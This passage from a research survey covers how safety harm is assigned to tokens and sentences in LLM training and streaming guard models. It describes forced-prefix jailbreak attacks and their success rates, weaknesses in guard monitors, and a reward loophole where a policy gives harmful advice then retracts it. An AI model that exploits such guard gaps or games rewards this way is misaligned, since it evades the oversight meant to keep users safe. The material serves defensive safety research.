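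Causal contributions also depend on the policy. If the model learns to follow "Of course" with an offer to find a locksmith, that opening no longer adds expected harm, while an annotator's mark on the old instructions remains valid. A trainer therefore has to keep re-estimating $V$, for example by sampling continuations from each point.

### How much the opening decides

The lock example is invented, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured a similar pattern in models of that time. They gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which had no safety training, and forced each response to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The experiment comes close to measuring causal contribution directly, so those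 five harmless words lowered expected harm by about 0.67 for Llama and 0.84 for Gemma.

They also forced Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, to begin its responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 forced tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens accounted for almost three quarters of the rise. The forced text came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5, so the experiment tested an attack, and Llama might behave differently after text it generated itself.

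Safety training had mostly changed how the chat models began their responses. On harmful answers, their next-token probabilities differed from those of the base models far more over the first few tokens than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the same decline in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens.

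Researchers disagree about why later tokens get weaker gradients. Young derives the pattern from the training objective. If the first $k$ tokens settle whether a response is harmful, later tokens contribute nothing and their gradients are zero. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related explanation, that a refusal tends to continue once it has begun, so training has little left to change in its later tokens. Bach and colleagues instead argue that the gradients weaken because later tokens depend on longer contexts. A response that turns harmful only at token 300 would help to tell these explanations apart. Young's theory predicts a strong gradient at that token, while an effect of position alone would make it weak.

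Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce safety deep in a response, however well the training runs, seems too strong. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a version that uses a staged curriculum. The curriculum raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the rejected responses from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. Young's theorem averages over responses that the policy writes, whereas DPO's loss includes every token of a prewritten rejected response. This is probably how training could affect tokens that the policy would rarely reach on its own.

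#### From "Sorry" to "illegal"

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that signal a refusal. They added a fixed vector to a chat model's internal activations to create a teacher model that refuses even harmless requests. At each position in the teacher's refusals, they listed the 200 tokens whose probability had risen most relative to the original model, then kept the 50 that appeared on the most lists.

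When Li and colleagues used only the first token of each response, the words selected for Qwen2.5-7B included openers such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When they used the first seven tokens, the top words were instead ones such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful". They interpret this as a shift from how to refuse to why to refuse. Seven tokens are still only the opening of a response, so the finding is compatible with early concentration. The method also selects words used for refusing and does not locate the harmful passage in an answer that complies.

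They then used 100 harmful prompts to train a copy of the original model to match the teacher on only those 50 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful responses across seven benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48% with no loss of average capability. On Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The results depended heavily on the choice of tokens. When they selected tokens from the original model's responses instead of the teacher's, the Llama list filled up with line breaks and other formatting, and the rate on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75% after training.

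Early concentration may also depend on the model writing from left to right. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked response and can fill in its positions in any order. Planting a phrase such as "The next step is" between tokens 40 and 160 produced harmful responses more often than planting "Sure, here is" at the start. The phrases differed as well as the positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. The result still fits the causal account, because a phrase planted anywhere in the response constrains whatever the model fills in afterwards.

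### Where the two notions come apart

In the lock response, an annotator can point to the harmful sentence. Other responses are harmful only as a whole, or contain a sentence that seems harmful by itself but is harmless in context. How a trainer scores these responses depends on its aggregation rule, which combines local scores into one. The trainer can use a classifier that scores each sentence by itself from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), then take the sum or the maximum. Or it can use a guard model that scores the text so far after every token, and keep only the last score. This last-prefix score rates the complete response.

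With invented scores, and a guard that judges complete texts well, four difficult cases come out like this:

| Case | Sum | Maximum | Last prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medicines, each safe alone but dangerous together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hateful slogan, quoted and then condemned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A correct dose without an essential warning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous advice, then withdrawn | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

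The sum and the maximum agree here because no case has more than one sentence with a high score. They differ when harm or scoring errors repeat across sentences. Twenty borderline sentences at 0.05 each have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 0.05, so small scoring errors can make a long answer look harmful under the sum. Under the maximum, thirty equally harmful sentences get the same score as one.

#### Harm by combination

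In the medicine case, suppose the policy recommends each of the two drugs in half of its answers, independently of the other. Expected harm is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after the first recommendation and 1 after the second, so the causal contributions are +0.25 and +0.5. The second recommendation gets twice the blame, whichever drug it names. This makes sense as a training signal because once the first drug is in the text, leaving out the second is certain to prevent the harm, though the split seems unfair when the danger comes equally from both drugs.

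It is less clear which part of the response is harmful. An annotator might highlight both recommendations or only the second. The boundary token, the first token at which the response so far is unsafe, is in the second recommendation. A classifier that scores each sentence separately detects no harm, and no way of combining its scores can reveal it.

#### A quotation in context

Suppose a student asks what an extremist leaflet said, and the answer quotes its slogan before explaining why it is false and cruel. If the policy almost always adds the explanation, the quotation raises expected harm only slightly, perhaps from 0.02 to 0.05, and the explanation then lowers it to zero. If the policy instead endorsed the slogan half the time, the same quotation would raise expected harm to 0.5, because a harmful continuation would be more likely. An annotator or classifier has to read what follows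 the quotation to label correctly where the harm occurs.

#### Harm by omission

An annotator cannot highlight a missing warning, but causal contribution still assigns blame to the tokens that the policy wrote instead. Suppose the policy leaves out the warning in 30% of its answers about a certain medicine. Expected harm stays at 0.3 while the answer gives the dose. When the answer changes topic without giving the warning, the warning becomes less likely to appear, and expected harm rises to 0.6. It rises to 1 at the end marker. The change of topic therefore contributes +0.3 and the end marker +0.4.

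These penalties only make stopping or changing the subject less likely. The more useful signal comes from answers that include the warning. The warning lowers expected harm from 0.3 to 0, so it gets a contribution of −0.3 and becomes more likely. A trainer who penalises only text marked as harmful would miss both these penalties and the credit for the warning.

#### Harm that the model takes back

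Suppose the cold-medicine answer recommends the dangerous combination and then says, "Don't take these together, I was wrong." If expected harm goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and back to 0.1, the mistake contributes +0.8 and the correction −0.8, so the policy learns to avoid the mistake and to correct it if it happens. The sum and the maximum give no credit for the correction. Last-prefix scoring doesn't penalize the mistake, so a policy can exploit it by giving harmful advice and then retracting it.

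A correction cannot undo some harms. A reader who has working instructions for a weapon still has them after the model apologises. If the judge accounts for this, the verdict stays at 1 whatever follows, so later tokens contribute nothing and the model has no incentive to stop. A sum over harmful sentences gives it an incentive, because stopping after three is penalised less than continuing to thirty.

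*From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of cumulative penalty. In training, each response begins with a harmful opening, and the reward falls as harmful content accumulates, so switching to a refusal at any point gets a higher reward than continuing. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of attacks that force such an opening fell from 27.1% to zero.

Qi and colleagues had earlier achieved much of this by training a model to imitate 256 examples in which a harmful answer of up to 100 tokens breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary tasks. In the forced-opening test, this cut the share of harmful responses after 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. Young instead proposes a penalty at each position for failing to turn back. Past the harm horizon, a penalty of strength $\mu$ adds $\mu$ to the log-odds of a recovery token if the trainer weights all positions equally.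 With $\mu = 5$, a model that turned back 1% of the time would in theory do so 60% of the time. Young also warns that breaking off can be worse than finishing the answer and adding context.

Turning back presumably requires the model to keep track of the harm, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-2's internal activations at the end of the prompt, and it separated harmful from safe requests with more than 98% accuracy. After the forced words "Sure, here is", its accuracy fell to about chance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal grows clearer deeper into a response if the experimenter inserts the marker that opens an assistant's turn and reads the activations there. The signal was much weaker at ordinary response tokens. These findings could both hold if the information remains in the model but the classifier of Zhou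 and colleagues, trained at one position, could not detect it at others.

### Penalising a token and stopping a response

Causal contribution is the better basis for a training penalty. It follows the exact gradient, credits warnings and corrections, and handles harm that no single sentence contains. The case for penalising only the text where harm appears is mainly practical. People can check a highlighted sentence, but $V$ has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate bias the update. A penalty on "Of course" may also spread to harmless requests, since the same weights produce that opening everywhere. And a policy that learns only to avoid the opening learns little about how to continue when an attacker supplies it. Starting some training responses from harmful openings, as Zhou and colleagues do, addresses this last problem while keeping causal contribution, because the outcome then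 depends on decisions later in the text.

Stopping a response while the user is reading it is a different problem. After "Of course, I can walk you through that", expected harm is 0.8, but the user has seen nothing harmful. If a guard stops there, one in five of the responses it cuts off would have been harmless, and it could safely have waited for the next sentence. This favours locating harmful text over predicting harm. However, if a guard waits for explicit harm, the user may already have seen some of it.

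Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) argue for forecasting in *Predict, Don't React*. Their guard, StreamGuard, estimates the average harm of likely continuations, which is $V(s_t)$ with other models used in place of the deployed one. They reject the simpler method of copying the final verdict to every prefix, because it would label neutral openings such as "I" or "The" unsafe whenever the response later became harmful. On 813 unsafe responses, the 8B version of StreamGuard intervened before the end of the first harmful sentence 92.6% of the time and missed 4.9% of the responses, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for a Qwen3Guard model trained to find the boundary. Their false alarm rates on a set of benign responses were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%, but the 3B version of StreamGuard had a higher rate than Qwen's 4B guard (6.0% against 4.9%).

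However, the timing test favours early stopping. Every response in it is unsafe, so the test never penalises a guard for stopping too soon, and in 91% of the responses the first sentence is the harmful one. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst sampled continuation instead of the average, its on-time intervention rate rose to 95.1%, but false alarms also rose, to 6.8%.

A sensible guard would therefore use a short look-ahead to locate harmful text and stop just before it appears, but even this fails in some of the hard cases. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a guard working during generation has no access to later tokens. It may therefore cut off the leaflet answer after the slogan, leaving the student with the quotation but not the condemnation. A guard can confirm that a warning is missing only at the end marker, after the user has read the dose.

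## How harmful sentences and tokens are labelled

To score sentences or tokens, a classifier needs training examples in which the harmful parts are marked, but most safety datasets have only one label per response. Developers get the finer labels from human annotators, other language models or grammar rules, or by assuming that a response is safe up to some point and unsafe after it. Nearly all of these methods come from work on guard models that cut off a response early, so the labels often mark the point where a guard should stop the response, and the text that makes it harmful may be elsewhere.

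### Marking by hand

The obvious method is to give annotators a response and a written policy and ask them to highlight the harmful text. However, annotators may disagree about where the highlight should begin and end. In the cold-medicine answer, one pharmacist might mark all 40 tokens of the dangerous recommendation, while another marks only the ten that name the second medicine. Their highlights overlap on only a quarter of the marked tokens, even though they fully agree about the danger. If the recommendation is a single sentence, their sentence labels still match.

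When Wu and colleagues asked people to mark errors in long answers, the annotators agreed poorly on the exact boundaries of an error and better on which sentences contained one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that people seldom agree on token labels. To test how quickly its streaming guard detects harm, the Qwen Team therefore asked annotators to pick the earliest sentence at which a response became unsafe or controversial. The team dropped every sample with inconsistent labels, which left 813 plain responses and 569 responses with reasoning traces.

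On the plain responses, the guard's first alarm fell in the marked sentence almost 86% of the time. These are presumably the same 813 responses that Kavumba and colleagues used to test StreamGuard, where the first sentence was the harmful one 91% of the time. If so, a guard that raised the alarm at the first token of every response would have done better than 86%. Dropping the disagreements probably also made the task easier by removing many responses in which the start of the harm is hard to place.

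Hand-marking is also too slow to produce the tens of thousands of long examples needed to train a guard. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that older hand-marked collections, such as the SemEval-2021 toxic-spans dataset, consist mostly of human-written texts under 200 words. The harmful responses in their own dataset average about 416 words.

### Three automatic ways to mark words

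Li, Sheng and colleagues tried three ways of producing word labels to train the Streaming Content Monitor, a guard that scores each token as a model generates it.

The **likelihood gap** method runs a harmful response through two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one "uncensored". Each version assigns a probability to every token given the text before it, and a token is labelled harmful if the two probabilities differ by about 0.5 or more. This takes little compute because neither model has to generate text. But a token can qualify only if at least one model gives it a probability of about 0.5 or more, and the name of a particular drug is rarely that predictable. Safety training also mostly changes how a model begins its responses, so the method probably marks the openings that commit a model to answering and misses many of the harmful details that follow.

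In **deletion**, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, has to make the response harmless by removing as few words as possible, and the removed words are labelled harmful. From "insurance fraud or property theft", for example, it should remove "fraud" and "theft". This requires a call to a commercial model, and the instructions that Li, Sheng and colleagues wrote for it contain odd examples, such as removing "request" from a polite refusal and "regardless of" from a sentence about treating people with respect. A model that copies these examples will mark harmless words in harmless sentences. The labels can also be arbitrary. Removing either medicine would make the cold-medicine answer safe, so which one is labelled harmful depends on the labelling model.

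Tokens can be labelled by part of speech. A language model first splits the response into sentences and labels each one harmful or harmless. A grammar tool then finds the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence, and these get the harmful label. Prepositions, conjunctions and other function words don't, on the assumption that content words carry most of the harmful intent.

Li, Sheng and colleagues inspected the output of the first two methods by hand and found neither good enough. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the monitor on each set of labels and used macro F1 to measure how well it separated harmful responses from benign ones. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and macro F1 is its average over the harmful and benign classes.

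| Labels used in training | Harmful responses caught | Benign responses flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | 99.2% | 17.4% | 89.9% |
| Deletion | 91.0% | 5.6% | 92.8% |
| Part of speech | 98.0% | 2.1% | 97.9% |

Training on the part-of-speech labels clearly produces the best detector of harmful responses, but the comparison doesn't measure whether those labels mark the right words. A guard can do well on this test by finding a few suspicious words anywhere in a harmful response and none in a benign one.

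The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 responses. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words are labelled harmful. The ratio of these figures suggests that the method marks about 70% of the words in a harmful sentence, so its word labels are close to sentence labels. It would skip the "with" in "take this with that", although the danger lies in the combination.

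The dataset also leaves out many difficult cases. Li, Sheng and colleagues kept a benign response only if the model had labelled all its sentences harmless. The number of benign responses fell from 29,564 to 16,245. If this filter explains the whole drop, the model labelled at least one sentence harmful in 45% of the responses that were benign overall. That wouldn't be surprising, since it was instructed to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences. The quoted slogan in the leaflet answer would count as sensitive, so the filter would remove the whole answer. A safety reward needs such examples to avoid punishing legitimate discussion.

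Li, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that a grammar rule may miss semantic and pragmatic factors that make a response harmful. The monitor partly compensates by learning from whole-response labels too. In training, it also predicts a score $h$ for the complete response, and an extra loss term connects this to $m$, the highest score of any token:

$$-\log(1 - h + hm)$$

The term penalises the monitor for classifying a response as harmful without flagging a harmful token in it. If $h$ is 0.9, the loss is 1.27 when the highest token score is 0.2 and 0.09 when it is 0.9. Without this term, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's macro F1 dropped from 97.9% to 92.5%. In use, the monitor stops a response after flagging a set number of tokens, which was four in the main tests. On average, it caught harmful responses after processing 18% of their tokens.

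### Sampling continuations and checking the prefix

The Qwen Team's method looks for a single boundary token in each response that already has an unsafe or controversial label. It works as follows:

1. Cut the response after each token in turn, and have several different language models continue it from there.
2. Judge each completed text with the guard that rates whole responses. The prefix is a candidate if at least 85% of the completed texts are unsafe or controversial.
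3. Give each candidate prefix to a large Qwen model, with the instruction to judge only the text so far and not to guess what comes next.
4. Take the first token at which both checks give an unsafe result as the boundary. Give that token and every later one the label of the whole response, and treat all earlier tokens as safe.

The team chose 85% because it matched human labels well in a pilot.

Applying the 85% rule to sampled continuations alone would blame many harmless tokens, because the rule tests how high expected harm is after a token, not how much the token changed it. Suppose an attacker's prompt makes 90% of responses harmful whatever the first word is. If the response begins with "The", 90% of the continuations will be harmful, so the word passes the threshold. But expected harm was already 0.9 before the word, so its causal contribution is zero.

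A labeller could compare each prefix's estimated harm rate with that of the previous prefix, but this needs many sampled continuations. With eight continuations per prefix and a true harm rate of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a five-point change would be too small to detect reliably. A judge that reads only the prefix avoids this problem because it looks for harm already in the text.

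The two checks can correct each other. In the lock-picking response, expected harm reaches 0.85 after the remark about patience, just enough to pass the threshold. The judge finds no instructions yet, so the boundary moves to the sentence that contains them. In the leaflet answer, the judge might flag the slogan because the condemnation comes later, outside the text it checks. But if most continuations condemn the slogan, the prefix falls below the threshold and isn't labelled unsafe.

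This precision takes a lot of computation. For a response of 500 tokens with eight continuations at each one, the models have to write 4,000 continuations. If each stops at the original response's length, labelling one response takes about a million generated tokens. This would hardly be practical during reinforcement learning, when the policy constantly writes new responses. A more practical approach is to label a fixed dataset once, train a guard on it, and then use the guard's scores, which take less computation.

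### Labels from an assumed order

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard without token labels. The guard is a small classifier (20 million parameters) that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors and outputs a harm score at each token. Training uses one label per response and assumes that a harmful response starts out safe, turns unsafe and stays unsafe. This assumption fits how such a guard is used, because it stops the response once the text is unsafe, so the score never needs to come down again.

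In training, the first ten tokens of every response have a target of "safe", and the last ten have the label of the whole response as their target. Two penalties shape the scores in between. With $p_t$ for the harm score at token $t$, they are the averages over the response of

$$|p_t - p_{t-1}| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; p_{t-1} - p_t)$$

The first discourages any change in the score, and the second discourages a fall.

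Neither penalty locates the harm, because the penalties are the same whether a score rising from 0 to 1 jumps at token 11, jumps at token 90 or climbs steadily. The classifier must learn the location by comparing responses. In safe answers, the targets and penalties keep the score low throughout, so the classifier learns that advice about rest and water is harmless. The dangerous combination appears only in unsafe answers, so training never pushes its score down. GRPO relies on the same kind of comparison to learn from a verdict that it applies to every token.

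The assumed order fails on very short responses. In a harmful reply of 12 tokens, the first ten and the last ten overlap, so tokens 3 to 10 have both "safe" and "unsafe" as targets. It also fails when a model gives dangerous advice and then withdraws it. If the judge labels the response safe, training pushes the dangerous advice towards a safe score. An unsafe label instead pushes the correction towards an unsafe score.

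Even so, Kelp detects harmful responses well. Li, Wu and colleagues trained it on FineHarm without the word labels, and it reached a macro F1 of 98.2%, compared with 97.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained with them. Kelp still reached 97.6% when a single flagged token was enough to classify a response as harmful. The word labels seem to have added little on this test, though the guards also differ in design, and the test again measures only how well they classify whole responses.

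Training with the assumed order does not help every classifier. Kelp, which keeps a running memory of the text, had an F1 of 0.83 on the WildGuard prompts with the assumed order and 0.51 with ordinary training, when a single flagged token decided the verdict. A simpler classifier that looked only at the current token scored 0.41 with the assumed order and 0.50 with ordinary training.

### When the harm starts at the first token

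A guard can learn where responses turn harmful only if some of its training examples turn harmful partway. Very few did in the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0. Lenin and colleagues say this is typical of guard training sets, although they counted only their own. Harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly over the responses, which is consistent with their claim because a response that is harmful from the first sentence can stay harmful to the end.

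On such data, a guard can predict most labels from the prompt and largely ignore the response. Pairs of safe and unsafe responses to 332 prompts exposed this shortcut. Each unsafe response turned harmful partway through. The first guard handled 13.9% of pairs correctly, flagged both responses in 45.8%, and flagged neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, half of its first flags came at least 40 tokens before the harm began.

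The guard flagged only the harmful response in about 46 pairs and never flagged only the safe one, which suggests that it read something in the responses and interpreted it correctly. Lenin and colleagues instead treat the lack of reversed pairs as further evidence that the guard took a shortcut and relied on the prompt, since a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. The double alarms and the early alarms are better evidence of that shortcut.

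A judge model labelled the first training set by quoting the earliest harmful stretch of each unsafe response, and software then located the quotation in the text. Responses on which two judges disagreed were not used in training. For the second training set, Lenin and colleagues had a model write a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so the exact start of the harm was known. Just over half of the 53,282 unsafe responses in this set begin with safe text. The shift from safe to harmful text may be more obvious in these constructed responses than in real answers that become harmful gradually.

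Each unsafe response in this set also has a safe partner that answers the same prompt. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe partners, the guard's false alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful responses it caught fell by 17 percentage points. Both responses in a pair have to come from the same model. In an early version they came from different models, and the share of pairs the guard handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six standard benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned in part to recognise the two models' writing styles.

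Standard benchmarks can give a higher score to the guard that is worse at finding where harm begins. Lenin and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the first guard on the new examples, then averaged its weights with those of the original. In an earlier round of this work, the fine-tuned guard alone detected 72.6% of the mid-response turns and had an average F1 of 76.3, while the averaged guard detected only 47.6% but had an F1 of 81.0. The released HaloGuard 2.0 is an equal average of this kind. Averaging is reasonable for filtering, but a developer who wants token scores for training might prefer the fine-tuned guard alone.

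### What the labels are worth as rewards

Suppose the cold-medicine answer names the second medicine at token 330, which makes the recommendation dangerous. If each labelling method works as intended, it will mark these parts of the 1,000-token answer as harmful:

| Method | Marked as harmful |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist's highlight | Tokens 301 to 340 |
| Deletion | The name of one medicine |
| Part of speech | About 28 of those 40 tokens |
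| Boundary token | Tokens 330 to 1,000 |
| Assumed order | The last ten tokens and an unknown stretch before them |

The boundary method marks 671 tokens, of which 660 come after the dangerous passage and are harmless. This makes no difference for a guard, which would have stopped the answer at token 330. In training, however, the policy writes the whole answer, and every token can affect the weights. If each marked token received a reward of −1, 98% of the penalty would fall on harmless text. The total penalty would also depend on how much text follows the harm. If the same recommendation came at the very end of the answer, the penalty would be 11 points instead of 671.

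A better use of the boundary is to give a reward of −1 at token 330 and zero everywhere else. The total is then the same as for one verdict on the whole response, and, as in the lock example, the penalty can still discourage the earlier choices that made the harm likely. Tokens after the boundary no longer get a penalty for harm that has already happened. The drawback is that a second harmful passage adds no penalty and a correction adds no reward.

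Timing errors also have different effects in training than in streaming moderation. If a streaming guard flags a response 40 tokens early, the user loses a little harmless text. If a trainer places the single penalty 40 tokens early, at token 290, the whole dangerous passage comes after the penalty and is not penalized. A penalty placed 40 tokens late still applies to the passage, along with some harmless text. Guards tuned to stop responses early are therefore biased toward the worse error for this kind of reward.

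All the automatic methods also depend on the verdict for the whole response, and locating the harm more precisely can't correct that verdict if it is wrong. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate guard, mostly on public benchmarks, they attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in safety policy. Li, Wu and colleagues found that the judge that came with the WildGuard dataset was 91% accurate against the human labels, so they switched to Kimi-K2, a general language model that reached 97%.

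Li, Sheng and colleagues ran a small test of their labels in training. They modified DPO by multiplying the loss term of each token in a rejected response by the monitor's harm score for that token, so that training penalizes tokens with low scores less. They trained an uncensored Llama model with standard DPO and with this weighted version, and had GPT-4.1 rate the harmlessness of its answers from 1 to 10.

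The average score across the eight published categories of harm was 3.3 before training, 3.5 after ordinary DPO and 4.2 with the token scores. Four fifths of the advantage over ordinary DPO came from one category, emotional harm, where the score was 7.2 instead of 2.6. For physical harm, the token version scored 3.9, no better than the model before training, while ordinary DPO scored 5.7. The two runs also used different settings for how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Li, Sheng and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

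## Training on sentence-level and token-level safety rewards

Suppose a guard has found the dangerous recommendation in the cold-medicine answer. The trainer gives a reward of −1 to the recommendation's last token, token 340, and zero to every other token. How much of the answer this penalty affects depends on how the training algorithm passes rewards back to earlier tokens.

### One penalty at token 340

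A token's reward-to-go is the sum of the rewards given at that token or later. Here it is zero for tokens 341 to 1,000, so the closing advice to see a doctor is not penalized. But it is −1 for tokens 1 to 340, so the first 300 are penalized even though they are sound.

PPO can use its decay $\lambda$ and its value function to assign the blame to still fewer tokens. Let $V$ again be the expected future reward. If one answer in eight contains the dangerous combination, $V$ is −0.125 at the start. Suppose it falls to −0.4 when the answer names the first medicine at token 305, and to −1 when it names the second at token 330, since the harm is then certain. After token 340 no penalty remains, so $V$ returns to zero. The table below gives the advantages with $\gamma = 1$. Its last column sums the squared advantages, which gives the variance of the update in the units $\sigma^2$ used earlier.

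| Reward and settings | Token 100 | Token 305 | Token 330 | Token 340 | Later tokens | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of −1, broadcast | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1,000 |
| Penalty at 340, $V = 0$, $\lambda = 1$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 340 |
| Penalty at 340, $V = 0$, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.60 | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalty at 340, accurate $V$, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 243 |
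| Penalty at 340, accurate $V$, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.00 | −0.44 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Placing the penalty correctly removes about two thirds of the variance by itself. Most of the remaining variance is noise from the 300 harmless tokens before the passage. An accurate value function helps surprisingly little when $\lambda$ is 1, because each token's advantage still includes everything that happened later in that answer. Removing the noise from the early tokens also requires $\lambda$ below 1, so that later outcomes count less toward their advantages.

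Without a useful value function, though, decay puts 87% of the penalty on the 40 dangerous tokens regardless of what caused the mistake. If the mistake began at token 20, where the model chose to list medicines instead of recommending rest, that choice receives less than one ten-millionth of the penalty. Only a value function that has learned that such lists are risky can shift much of the penalty back that far. With an accurate value function, token 340 gets no penalty, since the harm was already certain ten tokens earlier.

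*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the decay to argue for local rewards. It calculates that, at a decay of 0.95, a reward for a token 20 places before the end counts about 2.8 times as much when the trainer gives it at that token as when the trainer gives it at the end. For token 340 of a 1,000-token answer, the same formula gives a factor of about $5 \times 10^{14}$. But the calculation holds the value function fixed, and at $\lambda = 1$ the factor is 1. The factor measures how much the decay weakens a reward given at the end, which a developer could also fix by removing the decay and accepting more noise.

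### Rewarding the change in harm

Unlike a single penalty at the boundary, the sentence reward that Wu and colleagues used for toxic language also responds to later harm and to corrections. After each sentence, they scored all the text so far with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier that outputs a number from 0 to 1. If $P(y_{\le j})$ is the score of the first $j$ sentences, the reward for sentence $j$ is

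$$r_j = P(y_{\le j-1}) - P(y_{\le j})$$

that is, toxicity before the sentence minus toxicity after it. A sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward, and one that makes it less toxic gets a positive one. In the leaflet answer, with scores of 0 at the start, 0.9 after the slogan and 0.1 after the condemnation, the slogan gets −0.9 and the condemnation +0.8.

Over a response of $L$ sentences, the intermediate scores cancel:

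$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} r_j = P(\varnothing) - P(y) = \big(1 - P(y)\big) - \big(1 - P(\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $P(\varnothing)$ is the score before the model has written anything, so the model's choices cannot affect it. The other term, $1 - P(y)$, is the reward that Wu and colleagues gave for the complete text in their comparison runs. The two rewards therefore rank all responses to a prompt in the same order and have the same best policy, differing only in when the model receives them.

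This is a case of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what happens when a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learner. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function of the state. They proved that adding

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change it, unless the designer knows more about the task. A standard cautionary example is a simulated cyclist who earned a reward for riding towards a goal and learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward on every lap. With a potential, riding away costs as much as riding towards the goal earned, so a lap is worth nothing. The toxicity reward amounts to the whole-response reward plus a shaping term with $\Phi = -P$, apart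 from the constant. The potential has to be zero once the response has ended, so that nothing is left over.

#### What happens when a sentence score is wrong

Errors in local scores usually bias the gradient. Difference rewards are an exception, at least when $\lambda = 1$. The reward-to-go for a token in sentence $j$ is then $P(y_{\le j-1}) - P(y)$. The first term is fixed before the sentence begins, so it shifts the advantage of every possible continuation by the same amount. An error in that term therefore adds noise to the gradient but doesn't change its average.

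Suppose an answer about hygiene mentions that soap "kills" germs, and the classifier wrongly raises its score from 0.1 to 0.6. After the next sentence, 30 tokens later, the score drops back to 0.1. The two rewards are −0.5 and +0.5. Without decay, they cancel out for the sentence about soap. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and an untrained value function, the last token of that sentence gets the full −0.5 but only about +0.11 from the later reward, so training discourages a harmless sentence. The guarantee applies to total reward, and decay weakens it in practice.

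The formula for PPO's $\delta$ also shows that difference rewards help by giving the trainer an initial estimate of the verdict. A difference reward with a value function of zero gives the same $\delta$ at every step as the whole-response reward with $\Phi$ as the value function, again up to the constant. Wiewiora proves a similar result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For learners that store an estimate of $Q$ for each state and action, shaping leads to the same updates as starting from estimates based on the potential. The initial estimate should matter less as the value function improves, and it can't correct a wrong final score. If the judge misses the dangerous combination in the complete answer, the differences add up to the same mistaken reward.

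A difference reward also keeps the loophole of last-prefix scoring, since a retraction earns back nearly everything that the dangerous advice lost.

#### The detoxification experiment

The experiment by Wu and colleagues is a fairly clean test of credit assignment because the goal is the same under both rewards. They used PPO to train GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. These prompts are sentence beginnings from the web that tend to draw out toxic text. The model wrote at most 48 tokens per prompt. For each test prompt, they sampled four continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. They also measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model as a rough check on fluency, where lower is better.

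| Training | Toxicity, worst of four | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The single reward cut toxicity by about a third, and the sentence rewards cut it by more than half, with almost no loss of fluency. Toxicity also fell much faster with the sentence rewards. The figures are averages over three runs with no spread reported, so it's hard to judge how much of the gap is luck. Perspective both supplied the reward and measured the outcome, so a policy that exploited Perspective's errors would look like a success. That applies to both kinds of training, but a policy that optimises the reward faster would presumably also find those errors faster.

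The value function may have contributed to the gap. Wu and colleagues used a smaller GPT-2 for it because they ran short of memory, and sentence scores help more when the value function is weak.

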